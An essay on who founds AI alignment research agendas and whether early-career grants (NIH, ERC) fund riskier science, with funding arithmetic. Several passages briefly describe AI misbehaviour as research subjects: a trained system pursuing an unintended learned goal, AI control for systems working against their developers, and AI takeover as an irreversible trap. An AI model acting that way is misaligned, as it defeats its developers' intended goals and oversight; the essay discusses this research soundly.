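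| Guaranteed safe AI | Prove that a system's effects stay within set limits | ARIA changed its programme's aims |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | A non-profit is developing it |
| Emergent misalignment | Explain why training on one narrow bad habit can spread to others | Many follow-up studies |

Only learning from human preferences has become a routine part of how companies train their systems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers by scoring each clip. If two clips scored 2 and 1, the network predicted that a person would choose the first

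e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 73 percent

of the time. The system being trained then practised whatever raised its predicted score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a scoring rule by hand.

### The founders

The next table shows who proposed each agenda, starting with the lead, the person who seems to have done most to set it out. The last three columns describe only the lead. Career age is counted from a first paper, or from first research posts for people who published mainly online. The figures are approximate, and years in alignment are the least certain because many of these people began in their spare time.

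| Agenda and year | Proposers | Career age | Post and earlier field | Years in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, 2014 | Soares, Fallenstein | Under 1 | Non-profit; software | Under 1 |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016 | Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two others | 3 | Doctoral student; robotics | 1 |
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | Christiano, Leike and others | 7 | OpenAI; theoretical computer science | 5 |
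| Debate and amplification, 2018 | Christiano, Irving and others | 8 | OpenAI; as above | 6 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, 2018 | Kosoy | 4 | Part-time funding from MIRI; software | 4 |
| Learned optimisation, 2019 | Hubinger and others | 0 | New graduate; computer science | 1–2 |
| Circuits, 2020 | Olah and others | 5 | OpenAI; machine learning | 4 |
| Natural abstractions, 2021 | Wentworth | 2 | Short grants; data science | 2 |
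| Brain-like AGI safety, 2021 | Byrnes | Over 10 | Grant; physics | 2 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 | Christiano, Cotra, Xu | 11 | Head of ARC; theoretical computer science | 9 |
| Guaranteed safe AI, 2024 | Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and others | About 15 | Fixed term at ARIA; computing | 2 |
| Scientist AI, 2025 | Bengio and others | Over 35 | Tenured professor; machine learning | 2 |
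| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Betley, Evans and others | Under 5 | Non-profit; software | 2 |

The answer to who starts agendas depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Lead had a career age of ten years or less | 9 of 13 |
| Most senior proposer had a career age of ten years or less | 5 of 13 |
| Lead had no permanent post | 12 of 13 |
| Most senior proposer had no permanent post | 10 of 13 |
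| Lead had worked on alignment for three years or less | 8 of 13 |

Early-career researchers led most of these agendas, but more than half had someone more established among the proposers. For example, Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, counts as the lead on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but its most senior proposer is Stuart Russell, a professor who had finished his PhD thirty years earlier. Career age also depends on whether it is counted from the first paper or the PhD. Paul Christiano published his first papers as an undergraduate, so he passes the ten-year mark by 2021, but he was then only four years past his PhD, which he finished in 2017 according to the introduction to his interview with Filan. Steven Byrnes was nine years past his, so counting from the PhD would move both of them under ten years.

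Security gives the clearest result. Yoshua Bengio was the only lead with a permanent post, and the argument from security would have predicted more people like him. It is harder to separate youth from being new to the field:

- five agendas had leads who were both early-career and new to alignment;
- four had leads who were early-career but had already spent several years in alignment;
- three had leads with longer careers who were new to alignment;
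- only one, eliciting latent knowledge, had a lead with more than ten years of career and more than three in alignment.

In 2014 almost nobody had a long career in alignment. The people who might have been the field's senior researchers were in their twenties and thirties, or still working on something else. All seven agendas that began by 2020 had leads with a career age of ten years or less, compared with only two of the six that began later. The sample is small, and Christiano accounts for three of the thirteen agendas, but the pattern suggests that early agendas had young leads partly because there was hardly anyone else.

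Employers may matter as much as career stage. The leads of three agendas (learning from human preferences, debate and amplification, and circuits) worked at OpenAI when those agendas began, and all three agendas have attracted many researchers. The leads had access to computers and colleagues that someone working alone on a grant did not. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a new debate method by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving among that year's work.

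### People with a job to go back to

Soares, Kosoy, Wentworth and Byrnes all had professions outside AI research. Soares joined MIRI in April 2014 after working as a software engineer at Google, and was the main author of most of its technical agenda, according to *Nate Soares*, a speaker's biography from the think tank ITIF. MIRI announced the agenda that December, eight months after he arrived, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI had existed long before he joined, though, so he was partly organising problems that other people had found.

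Having a profession to fall back on gives a researcher a kind of job security that a list of their posts doesn't show. Lerner had to be at least 93 percent sure of keeping his job before a long shot made sense for him. By the same arithmetic, a fallback job would have to be at least 93 percent as good as the one he lost. A software engineer might easily find one that meets that standard on salary, but perhaps not on the work itself if alignment is what they care about.

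John Wentworth describes his route into independent research in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He never went to graduate school, left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, and got his first grant about a year later. He was 29 when he wrote the guide, and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed that people and AI systems will tend to learn the same high-level concepts, because the physical world can be summarised in only a few good ways. If so, it should be much easier to find human concepts inside an AI. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would pick out the natural concepts in any environment. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Natural abstractions* puts the number of people working full-time on the subject in 2025 at between one and ten.

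Byrnes had a PhD in physics and a job at Draper, a research laboratory near Boston, when he took up alignment as a hobby in 2019. He thought his first original ideas were bad, but he had others and wrote about them for about a year before he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on risks from AI. The fund rejected him, but somebody passed the application on, and a few months later he received an offer from another source. Byrnes credited a lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them decides how to spend it, in the post announcing that he was going full time. He might have remained a physicist who did alignment as a hobby if nobody had forwarded his application. He was still working on the agenda in August 2026.

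### A theory that began in spare time

Vanessa Kosoy had a degree in mathematics but had not trained as a researcher. She told Will Petillo in an interview about her agenda that she had spent a long career in software, mostly writing computer vision algorithms. She had also managed research teams and run a startup. Around 2014 she came across papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on mathematical models of general intelligence. She worked on her own ideas in her free time and posted them on LessWrong, a discussion site. She was then invited to workshops, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her. A later grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let her work full-time.

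*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her updated account, dates her first description of the agenda to 2018. She starts from Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, and asks what such models lack as a theory of real agents. One gap concerns traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. A learner that explores by trial and error will do badly in a world with traps, because it may have to fall into one to discover it. An AI takeover would be a trap for people, so the theory needs to explain how an agent can learn safely when certain experiments are off limits.

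Kosoy's agenda is a slow long shot. She told Petillo that she thought AI capable of threatening human survival was probably still several decades away, and that theory was the best use of whatever time policy could gain. MIRI's leaders expected much less time and turned to policy instead. If they are right about the time left, the agenda is probably too slow to help, however good the mathematics is.

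In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to add a third researcher to her group, which consisted of her and Alex Appel. The group had spent about $400,000 in a year, from five sources including ARIA and MIRI. The request raised nothing. On her profile page, Kosoy now describes herself as a PhD student at the Technion, an Israeli university, and says that her doctoral research and her work for the group are the same. She started her agenda before earning a doctorate, whereas most academics earn one before they lead an agenda.

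### A famous professor changes direction

Yoshua Bengio was 60 when he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in early 2025. He finished his PhD in 1991 and has been a professor at the University of Montreal since 1993. He kept working on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award for the results. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he turned most of his attention to the risks of AI.

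Most companies are building agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Bengio's alternative would develop theories to explain what it observes, and answer questions by weighing those theories against each other. It would have no goals. It could check the plans of AI agents.

In an invented example, an agent proposes a change to a power grid. The Scientist AI gives a 50 percent weight to a theory on which the change has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, 30 percent to one on which the chance is 5 percent, and 20 percent to one on which it is 40 percent. The overall chance of harm is

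0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%

so a guard that blocks anything above 2 percent would stop the plan, even though the most likely theory would have let it through. The proposal is a long shot because nobody knows whether a system can become good enough at explaining the world to supervise powerful agents without becoming an agent itself.

Like Brandt, Bengio had a secure salary and was new to alignment. But he had also worked on AI for more than three decades, and the proposal uses his earlier research on networks that generate many possible explanations in proportion to how likely they are. He may have brought a useful method to a new subject, or he may have been reluctant to give up an old favourite.

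Bengio's standing made the largest difference when he raised money. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors, or about 75 times what Kosoy's group spent in a year. Donors had good reason to think that Bengio could hire well and run a large project, but his fame is weak evidence that his idea is more likely to work than Kosoy's.

### A professor and a doctoral student

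Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning began at the University of California, Berkeley. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) started from an existing method in which a robot watches a person and works out what they are trying to achieve. An obvious flaw in that method is that a robot watching someone make coffee could learn to want coffee for itself. A less obvious one is that the method treats the person as acting alone, when a person who knows the robot is learning would often do better to teach it.

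They therefore described the situation as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items, and then the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

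Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person values the two almost equally. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed the person was simply maximising would conclude that staples are much better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each earns the person only 1.00, but it shows the robot that the two are about equally valuable. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1.

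*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* doesn't record which of its four authors had the idea, but its references include related earlier work by the three senior ones. In 1998, Russell had proposed working out goals from behaviour. Pieter Abbeel had written about robots that learn from demonstrations, and Anca Dragan about robots that move in ways that show what they intend. Hadfield-Menell, the first author, was a doctoral student with a national fellowship, and Russell had tenure, so neither would have lost much if the idea had failed. That may be one advantage of pairing a student with a tenured researcher.

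Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a much faster way to solve these games. In the larger problems that could now be solved, the simulated person taught and the robot treated the person's actions as teaching. Christiano and colleagues noted that their own method could be seen as a special case of the framework, in which the person may only state preferences, but they trace the method mainly to earlier experiments with human ratings and rankings. Hadfield-Menell has since become a professor. According to SCAI's contributor biography *Stephen Casper* (2025), he advises doctoral students at MIT.

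### What a list of founders leaves out

An agenda's starting date is partly a matter of choice. Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach of their 2017 paper on learning from human preferences to studies from 2012 and 2014, and describe their own contribution as making it work on much harder tasks. A table that dated this agenda to 2012 would list different founders.

The origin of learned optimisation is also hard to date. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what happens if training produces a system that itself pursues an objective, and whether that objective would match the one its developers intended. Hubinger gave Filan the example of a system trained to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. If developers then put the arrow in the middle of a larger maze,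 the system might go to the arrow instead of the end. Its earlier behaviour would not have revealed which goal it had learned.

On his résumé, Hubinger says he came up with the idea for the paper as an intern at MIRI and organised a group to work on it. He was an undergraduate at the time and graduated a month before the paper appeared. The résumé lists the internship as summer 2017, but it lists the same months for an internship at Google, so one of the dates is probably wrong. His role is also self-reported, and four people shared equal credit for the paper. According to Arb Research, he now leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment work.

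The thirteen agendas are a selection. Arb Research's survey divides the field into about 70, and adding or dropping a few could change the counts. For example, the thirteen omit AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of systems that may be working against their developers. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research did much to establish it. If it were included, early-career researchers would probably have led 10 of 14 agendas.

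A bigger problem is that some research has no founder. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, which explains how the survey's authors compiled their list, calls the routine work of adjusting models' behaviour "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Arb Research thinks more than 500 people work on it full-time. A table of founders can't include this work, so it favours agendas that one strong personality can start. The authors say their earlier lists relied more on charisma, and that in 2025 they grouped agendas more by type of solution.

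The most serious omission is failed attempts. The survey has a "Graveyard" section for agendas known to be inactive, but an idea has to attract some attention to be listed there. The survey tries to include early work that is hard for outsiders to follow, and says it generally fails. Somebody who lived on savings for two years and never posted anything will not appear, nor will a professor who spent a sabbatical on alignment and quietly returned to physics. The table therefore favors whichever group, junior or senior, has more of these failures.

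As with Nobel Prizes, the comparison depends on the size of each group. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that alignment had recruited mostly very young people, often undergraduates, partly because they had no other career path to leave and would work for little pay. He thought this had left the field short of people with broad technical knowledge. Early-career researchers led 69 percent of the agendas in the table. If they made up 85 percent of the field, each established researcher was about two and a half times as likely as an early-career one to lead an agenda. If they made up 60 percent, each early-career researcher was about one and a half times as likely as an established one, so the same nine agendas could support either side.

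### How to make a fair comparison

A fair comparison would select people when they set out to start an agenda, before their results were known. A funder could include everyone who applied for an alignment grant in certain years, even those it rejected. University departments and companies would need to add people who began such work on their existing salaries, or the sample would miss most researchers with secure jobs.

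For each person, the record should give career age, years in alignment, how long their income was guaranteed, and what other job they could have taken. People who don't know the applicants' names should then judge how likely each plan was to fail and how valuable success would be. Otherwise the comparison might be between a junior researcher's long shot and a senior researcher's safe project. Byrnes's case suggests keeping unfunded applicants in the sample, since some of them carry on anyway.

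The results should include people who left the field. They should also include the cost of each attempt, because a $30 million attempt ought to achieve more than one funded by a single salary.

Such a study would need many people, because successes are rare. If 5 percent of attempts by one group succeeded and 10 percent by the other, the study would need about 430 attempts in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By one estimate, only about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and most of them were not trying to start a new agenda.

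An easier version could follow the agendas in the survey's first edition, from 2023, and see which were still active, had changed their goal or had reached the "Graveyard" by 2026. It would miss attempts that ended before 2023 but include later failures. A study could also measure something more common than success, such as whether a project produced a clear answer, good or bad, within two years. If 30 percent of one group's projects did so and 50 percent of the other's, about 90 projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

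## Do grants reserved for early-career scientists pay for riskier work?

Nobody in alignment keeps a list of the people who tried to start an agenda and failed, but funders in older sciences know which applicants they rejected. Some of these funders also reserve grants for early-career scientists, partly in the hope of getting bolder research. If that works, it would be a reason to fund people like Dov Lerner, who is 28 and has ten months left on his grant, to take alignment's long shots.

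One of two arguments for such grants is that scientists have their best ideas when they are young. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, wanted to free bright people to pursue risky ideas "during their most creative years" (quoted by Matthews and colleagues). The ages of Nobel winners give this claim about age only limited support.

The other argument is that early-career scientists struggle to get money however good their ideas are. Matthews and colleagues report that the average age at which scientists won a first NIH grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2008. In 2006 the NIH funded 14.8 percent of proposals from first-time applicants and 17.5 percent of those from people it had funded before. Matthews's team could trace the funding of 45 American laureates. Sixteen of them had no NIH grant of their own for the early work that won the prize, and seven of those sixteen worked under someone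 else's NIH grant.

Part of the obstacle is the requirement for preliminary data, meaning early results that suggest a project will work. A scientist with a running laboratory can collect them with money from an existing grant, but a beginner can't. Even senior scientists rarely have them for a truly new idea. Dropping the requirement therefore helps both beginners and scientists with risky ideas, while reserving grants for early-career scientists helps only beginners, who may use the money for safe work.

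### How the schemes work

The table compares three early-career schemes with the NIH Pioneer Award, which is open to researchers at any career stage. The European Research Council (ERC) is the European Union's main funder of basic research in all fields. The NIH amounts exclude overheads.

| Award | Who can apply | Money | What the funder looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH New Innovator | Up to 10 years past final degree or clinical training, no major NIH grant yet | Up to $475,000 a year for 5 years | A bold project |
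| NIH Early Independence | People finishing a doctorate or clinical training | About $250,000 a year for up to 5 years | An exceptional beginner with a supportive host |
| ERC Starting Grant | 2 to 7 years past the PhD; up to 10 years from 2027 | Up to €1.5 million over 5 years | Excellence, with risk encouraged |
| NIH Pioneer | Anyone | $700,000 a year for up to 5 years | A new and risky direction |

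None of the three NIH awards requires preliminary data. NIH (2026) says the New Innovator Award exists mainly because early-career scientists may have exceptional ideas but lack the data that ordinary reviewers want. Winners may change the direction of their research as they see fit. NIH expects to make about 30 awards in this round.

The New Innovator Award offers less job security than its five years suggest, because it funds winners' research but they can still lose their jobs. Applicants need an independent research position at an American institution by September 2027, so an institution must already have agreed to employ them. Lerner had no such position and could not apply unless a university promised him one.

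The Early Independence Award lets new graduates who don't yet have an independent post skip the postdoc, the years of supervised work that most scientists do after a doctorate. A host institution must promise the applicant an independent position, and each institution may nominate only two people. According to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency expects to make about ten awards in 2027, and about one in five applications succeeded between 2021 and 2025. Reviewers focus on the person and the host, so the award can easily go to somebody with a safe project.

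The ERC is widening eligibility for its Starting Grants. Its president, Maria Leptin, said the existing limits had to change because careers vary so much between countries and fields, according to Times Higher Education's *Scholars eligible for grants straight after PhD under ERC rules*. The ERC also mentions the rapid growth in applications and the burden on reviewers.

All of these limits depend on when applicants earned a degree, not on their age, so someone who finishes a doctorate at 50 can apply for any of the early-career awards. Hanne Brandt, the 56-year-old physicist who moved into alignment last year, can't. If she worked in biomedicine, the Pioneer Award would suit her, because NIH requires applicants to take up a new scientific direction and to spend at least 51 percent of their research time on it for the first three years. In its 2026 call, the Department of Health and Human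 Services, NIH's parent department, promises winners unusual freedom to change course because the research is risky. But NIH (2026) planned to make only eight awards.

### Does the ERC choose novel scientists?

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 with the motto "high risk/high gain." In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) tested whether the ERC's panels followed it, using 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013, including many that failed. Veugelers had sat on the ERC's governing council, which makes the study's criticism of the ERC more credible.

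They couldn't read the proposals, so they judged each applicant's taste for risk from papers published in the five years before the application. A paper counted as highly novel if it cited pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and if those pairs were distant enough to put it in the top 1 percent of its field and year. In large samples, such papers are more likely than others both to become hits and to be among the least cited. About 14 percent of applicants had at least one highly novel paper.

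The raw success rates show no strong penalty for these applicants. The penalty appears when the comparison is between people with the same number of papers, in the same field, country and year, and with equally strong citation records. Veugelers and colleagues used a model that places each applicant on a bell-curve scale, where a 10 percent chance of funding, about the ERC's average, sits at −1.28. A highly novel paper moves an early-career applicant down by 0.213. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*, the new chance is

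Φ(−1.28 − 0.213) = 6.8 percent

The same calculation for established applicants, where the shift is 0.172, gives 7.3 percent.

| | Chance without a novel paper | Chance with one | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career applicants | 10% | 6.8% | 5.4% to 8.3% |
| Established applicants | 10% | 7.3% | 5.6% to 9.4% |

The data clearly show a penalty for both early-career and other applicants, but they don't clearly show a larger one for early-career applicants. Veugelers and colleagues report that the penalty is larger for early-career applicants, and the abstract of the published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), still says "especially". But the difference between the two groups is half a percentage point, less than half its margin of uncertainty.

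The hint of an extra penalty for early-career applicants is stronger among people with a novel paper but no highly cited one. In this group, the success rate of early-career applicants fell from 10 percent to 6.2 percent, while that of established applicants fell only to 8.3 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The gap between the two could also be due to chance, and other checks weaken it. The extra penalty appears in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences. It shrinks if "novel" means the top 5 percent of papers instead of the top 1 percent, and it disappears if novelty is measured by how rare the pairs of journals are instead of whether they are new.

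A study of grants in Japan, which Veugelers and colleagues cite, is better evidence of a bias toward senior researchers. It found that novel ideas were more likely to win competitive grants when they came from senior researchers than from junior ones. Reviewers may give established scientists the benefit of the doubt. If so, Brandt could propose a strange idea with less risk of rejection than Lerner could, even to a panel that promised to ignore reputation.

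### Why panels pass over novel work

In the first round, an ERC panel of 12 to 16 members judged between 100 and 200 applications, seeing only a short proposal and a CV for each. Panel members commonly looked up citation counts, although the ERC didn't ask for them. That hurts people who do novel work, because novel papers take longer to become well cited, appear in less prestigious journals and get many of their citations from other fields. It should hurt early-career applicants most, since their papers have had the least time to be cited. Having one of the most cited papers in a field roughly doubled an applicant's chance, from 10 to 20 percent.

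In the second round, panels read full proposals and consulted outside experts, but early-career applicants with novel papers still did worse. Panels normally aimed for consensus, and risky proposals divide opinion. Suppose five reviewers give a safe proposal 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6, an average of 6.8, and a long shot 10, 10, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 6. A panel that wants agreement will fund the safe one. A funder that let any reviewer who gave a 10 insist on funding the proposal would fund the long shot, but also many bad ideas that only one reviewer strongly favored.

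Other funders show the same pattern. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) looked at all the applications to a large Swiss research programme and found that scientists who do novel work were more likely than others to apply but got lower ratings and less money. So a shortage of adventurous applicants doesn't seem to be the problem, at least in Switzerland.

### What happens after the grant

Veugelers and colleagues also checked whether winning an ERC grant made people bolder. They compared each applicant's chance of publishing at least one highly novel paper in the five years before applying and the five years after. Among early-career applicants, winners' chances rose relative to those of applicants who reached the second round and lost. Established applicants showed no such effect.

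The argument from security predicts this. Most established applicants already had a safe post and other sources of money, so a grant changed little for them. Lerner would gain much more from five years of income.

Most of the gap, however, came from a decline among the losers. By the model's estimates, an early-career researcher's chance of publishing a highly novel paper, if it started at 14 percent, would rise to about 17 percent after winning and fall to about 11 percent after losing. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that reviewers don't reward risk and that it is better to look safe next time.

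About half of second-round applicants won, so there was roughly one rejected finalist for each winner. If the rejected finalists would otherwise have carried on as before, the scheme may have produced no extra novel work among finalists overall. But they might have drifted towards safer research anyway, and the effect disappears with either of the looser measures of novelty. Five years is also a short time for a new line of research to be published. The study gives weak evidence that grants free early-career winners to take risks, and more reason to worry that rejection teaches losing applicants to avoid them.

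### Do the NIH awards buy riskier research?

The NIH paid the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research group that advises the US government, to evaluate all three of its awards. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award Program* (Tinkle et al., 2016) compared the 115 people who won the award between 2007 and 2009 with 115 scientists at the same career stage who had just won their first R01, the NIH's standard research grant. It matched the two groups on gender, degree, type of institution, subject, year of award and earlier publications.

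Both groups rated statements about their research from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | New Innovators | R01 holders |
|---|---|---|
| My research differed from what the NIH usually funds | 1.59 | −0.26 |
| I had little or no preliminary data when I applied | 0.49 | −1.38 |
| The research was a significant departure from earlier research | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| The research was at odds with prevailing thinking | 1.39 | 0.93 |

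Only 49 New Innovators and 42 R01 holders replied, and people who have won an award for bold research may be inclined to see themselves as bold. The answer about preliminary data is harder to dismiss because it concerns a fact rather than how they see themselves. Senior scientists also rated the New Innovators' research as riskier and more innovative, but the evaluators chose these reviewers for their long experience with standard grants, which might make anything unusual look risky to them.

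The New Innovators published fewer papers from their awards and took longer to do it, but those papers were cited more. When the evaluators counted everything each person published after the award, there was no difference in citations. The award did not speed up or slow down careers. But more than a third of the winners had not won a new R01 by the time of the study, and a few told interviewers that their universities did not count the award towards tenure because it wasn't an R01, so a grant meant to support risky work still left their careers at risk.

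Winners of the NIH Early Independence Award did well, but nobody measured whether their work was any more likely to fail. Tinkle, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative*, found that winners' papers were cited more than those of other early-career grant holders, and that the two groups were equally likely to get tenure and further NIH grants. Winners had more trouble setting up a laboratory and felt less ready to manage technical staff. So a carefully chosen graduate can skip the postdoc without obvious harm.

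The Pioneer Award is a useful comparison because it funds risky work by scientists of any age. In *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award*, Lal, Wilson and colleagues (2012) followed the first 35 winners. On measures of impact, the winners did as well as or better than 35 matched R01 holders, and as well as or worse than Howard Hughes investigators, who had more money. They also did as well as or better than 30 unsuccessful finalists with similarly risky proposals, except on a measure of how interdisciplinary the research was, where the finalists did better.

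Money explains some of this. Pioneers got $2.5 million each over five years, excluding overheads, which is more than a typical R01. Lal and colleagues therefore also compared the 35 Pioneer Awards with 30 random sets of R01s, each set costing the same in total as the awards. Each set contained two to three times as many grants and produced more papers, but the Pioneers' work did as well or better on citations. NIH summarised the evaluation as finding Pioneer research "highly innovative with higher impact" than R01s, but the evaluators' own wording on impact was slightly weaker, "as well as or higher".

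The experts who judged the Pioneers read each scientist's five top papers. That is a reasonable way to find successes, but it can't show how many projects failed, and a programme that funds long shots should have many failures. The New Innovator evaluation has the same problem, because its reviewers mostly read papers the winners had supplied.

Nobody has compared the New Innovators with the Pioneers directly. But both programmes asked for bold projects, did not require preliminary data and let winners change direction, and both groups did well compared with standard grant holders. There is no evidence that the programme for new graduates, where reviewers focus on the person, funds riskier work. Reserving money for early-career scientists seems to affect risk-taking less than what the funder asks for and what reviewers reward.

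### What alignment's funders pay for

Alignment funders also sort people by career stage. Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme, for instance, has separate fellowships for senior and early-career researchers. But the clearest figure on funding for ambitious alignment research isn't tied to career stage.

It comes from Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In *That seems like a very nonstandard use of the term "Constellation"*, a page of Nadeau's comments from online discussions, he answers the worry that funders push researchers away from ambitious problems. He could quickly think of about $40 million in grants that Coefficient Giving had made over the previous year, many of them in the last few months, for work that met three conditions:

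- it was technical research;
- the people doing it wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the literature on LessWrong very well;
- they were using mathematical methods to get stronger assurance that AI is safe.

This is a rough estimate from memory, and Nadeau thought there were probably more such grants. He offered it as a limit on how strongly funders could be discouraging ambition, not as proof that they weren't. He also said that $40 million was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, spends in a year. He said it was also more than Coefficient Giving had spent on its two main calls for safety research in 2023 and 2024, although Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more.

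That total would pay for a hundred groups the size of Vanessa Kosoy's for a year. But her request for a third researcher failed, so a large total doesn't mean every theorist finds money easily.

Nadeau sets no condition on age, career age or whether someone has a permanent post. Lerner, with eight years in the field, would meet his condition about the literature, but Brandt, with one year, might not. His conditions also describe a method more than a level of risk. Much of the work that meets them is probably a long shot, as ARC's is, but a modest theorem that was almost sure to be proved would also qualify.

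AI company salaries may discourage long shots more than grants do. In the same debate, one researcher guessed that Steven Byrnes, who has funding for his brain-like AI agenda, could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. A grant that covers three years of Lerner's living costs would protect him from failure but would not make up a pay difference that large.

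Another bottleneck is finding people who can judge the proposals. Nadeau says Coefficient Giving made more and better grants in interpretability and theory because of a colleague who knew those fields well. The colleague could suggest projects, assess them quickly and defend them to others. The colleague funded dozens of projects, many by people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Nadeau was encouraging people to apply for grantmaking jobs at the time, so he had a reason to make the work sound important.

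Giving one person the power to approve grants isn't enough by itself to ensure that risky work gets funded. Veugelers and colleagues describe a programme at the US National Science Foundation that let staff fund risky projects without outside review. Staff used only a small part of the money available, even though a number of the projects they funded had transformative results.

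## Can senior researchers back long shots that juniors carry out?

Grant schemes choose between junior and established applicants, but a senior and a junior researcher can also share a long shot. In the usual proposal, the senior researcher is the sponsor and provides judgement, money and protection, while the junior one provides years of full-time work and a fresh view of the problem.

Hanne Brandt and Dov Lerner only partly fit these roles. Brandt, the tenured physicist, can offer money and some protection, but after one year in alignment she can't easily tell a new idea from one that people tried and dropped in 2021. Lerner is 28 but has spent eight years in the field, and he can tell the difference. If she hired him, he would supply judgement as well as time, and she would supply a fresh view. He would still need her to absorb the consequences if the project failed, which he can't do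 himself.

### Who pays when the project fails?

When a senior researcher sponsors a junior's long shot, the junior usually bears the risk. If a two-year project fails, the sponsor has spent some money and still has other projects, while the junior has a thin record and an expired contract. The sponsor can reduce that risk by promising to keep the junior on even if the project fails.

In the earlier example, such a promise made the long shot worthwhile for Lerner only if he was at least 93 percent sure it would hold. Few informal promises are that reliable. Suppose Brandt is 96 percent likely to have grant money when the project ends, and 96 percent likely to still want to spend it on Lerner. The chance of both is about 92 percent, so he should turn her down, even though she is sincere and well funded. A written contract that runs past the end of the project would be worth much more to him.

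Lerner needs less trust in Brandt to take the long shot if she promises to keep him only when he fails at it. The safe project is then worth 9.9 to him, the same as with no promise. The long shot is worth 2.0 plus 9.5 times the chance that she keeps her promise (a 95 percent chance of failing, times a post worth 10). The threshold therefore falls to 7.9 ÷ 9.5, or 83 percent. Her 92 percent chance of keeping it would then be enough. A general promise to look after him works less well because it makes the safe project more attractive too. Brandt can make the narrower promise because she sees what he is working on.

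The job Lerner gets after a failure could also be with another employer, as long as it is about as good. A sponsor can improve Lerner's chances of getting one by telling the next employer what he attempted. A hiring committee that knows he failed at a long shot should think only slightly less of him for it. This only helps if the committee believes the sponsor, who may be tempted to describe an ordinary failure as a failed long shot.

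Sponsors can bear losses more easily than juniors because they can spread them. A director who backs ten people on separate projects, each with a 5 percent chance of success, has about a 40 percent chance of at least one success, though each of the ten people still has a 95 percent chance of failing. The guarantee also costs the director less than it seems, since someone who stays on after a failure keeps working. But the projects have to be really separate, because ten juniors working on ten versions of the director's favourite idea will probably all fail together.

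### What kind of sponsor helps?

There is some evidence from biomedicine that pairing juniors with experienced colleagues leads to work that uses newer ideas. In Packalen and Bhattacharya's study, according to Nature News, the papers most likely to use new ideas had an early-career first author, who usually does most of the research, and a mid-career last author. Young researchers were generally more likely to try new ideas, but the very newest did not share this advantage, which fits Packalen's comment that the young "also need some mentorship". The abstract of *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* warns against "unconditional idolatry of youth over experience".

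The physicist Paul Ginsparg told Nature News that learning new ideas and refitting a laboratory for them might take a couple of years, and that established researchers have trouble finding that time. If he is right, the junior mainly contributes time, and Brandt could be fully open to a new idea and still need Lerner to work on it. Ginsparg also wondered whether established researchers use new ideas but mention them deeper in their papers, where a search of titles and abstracts would miss them.

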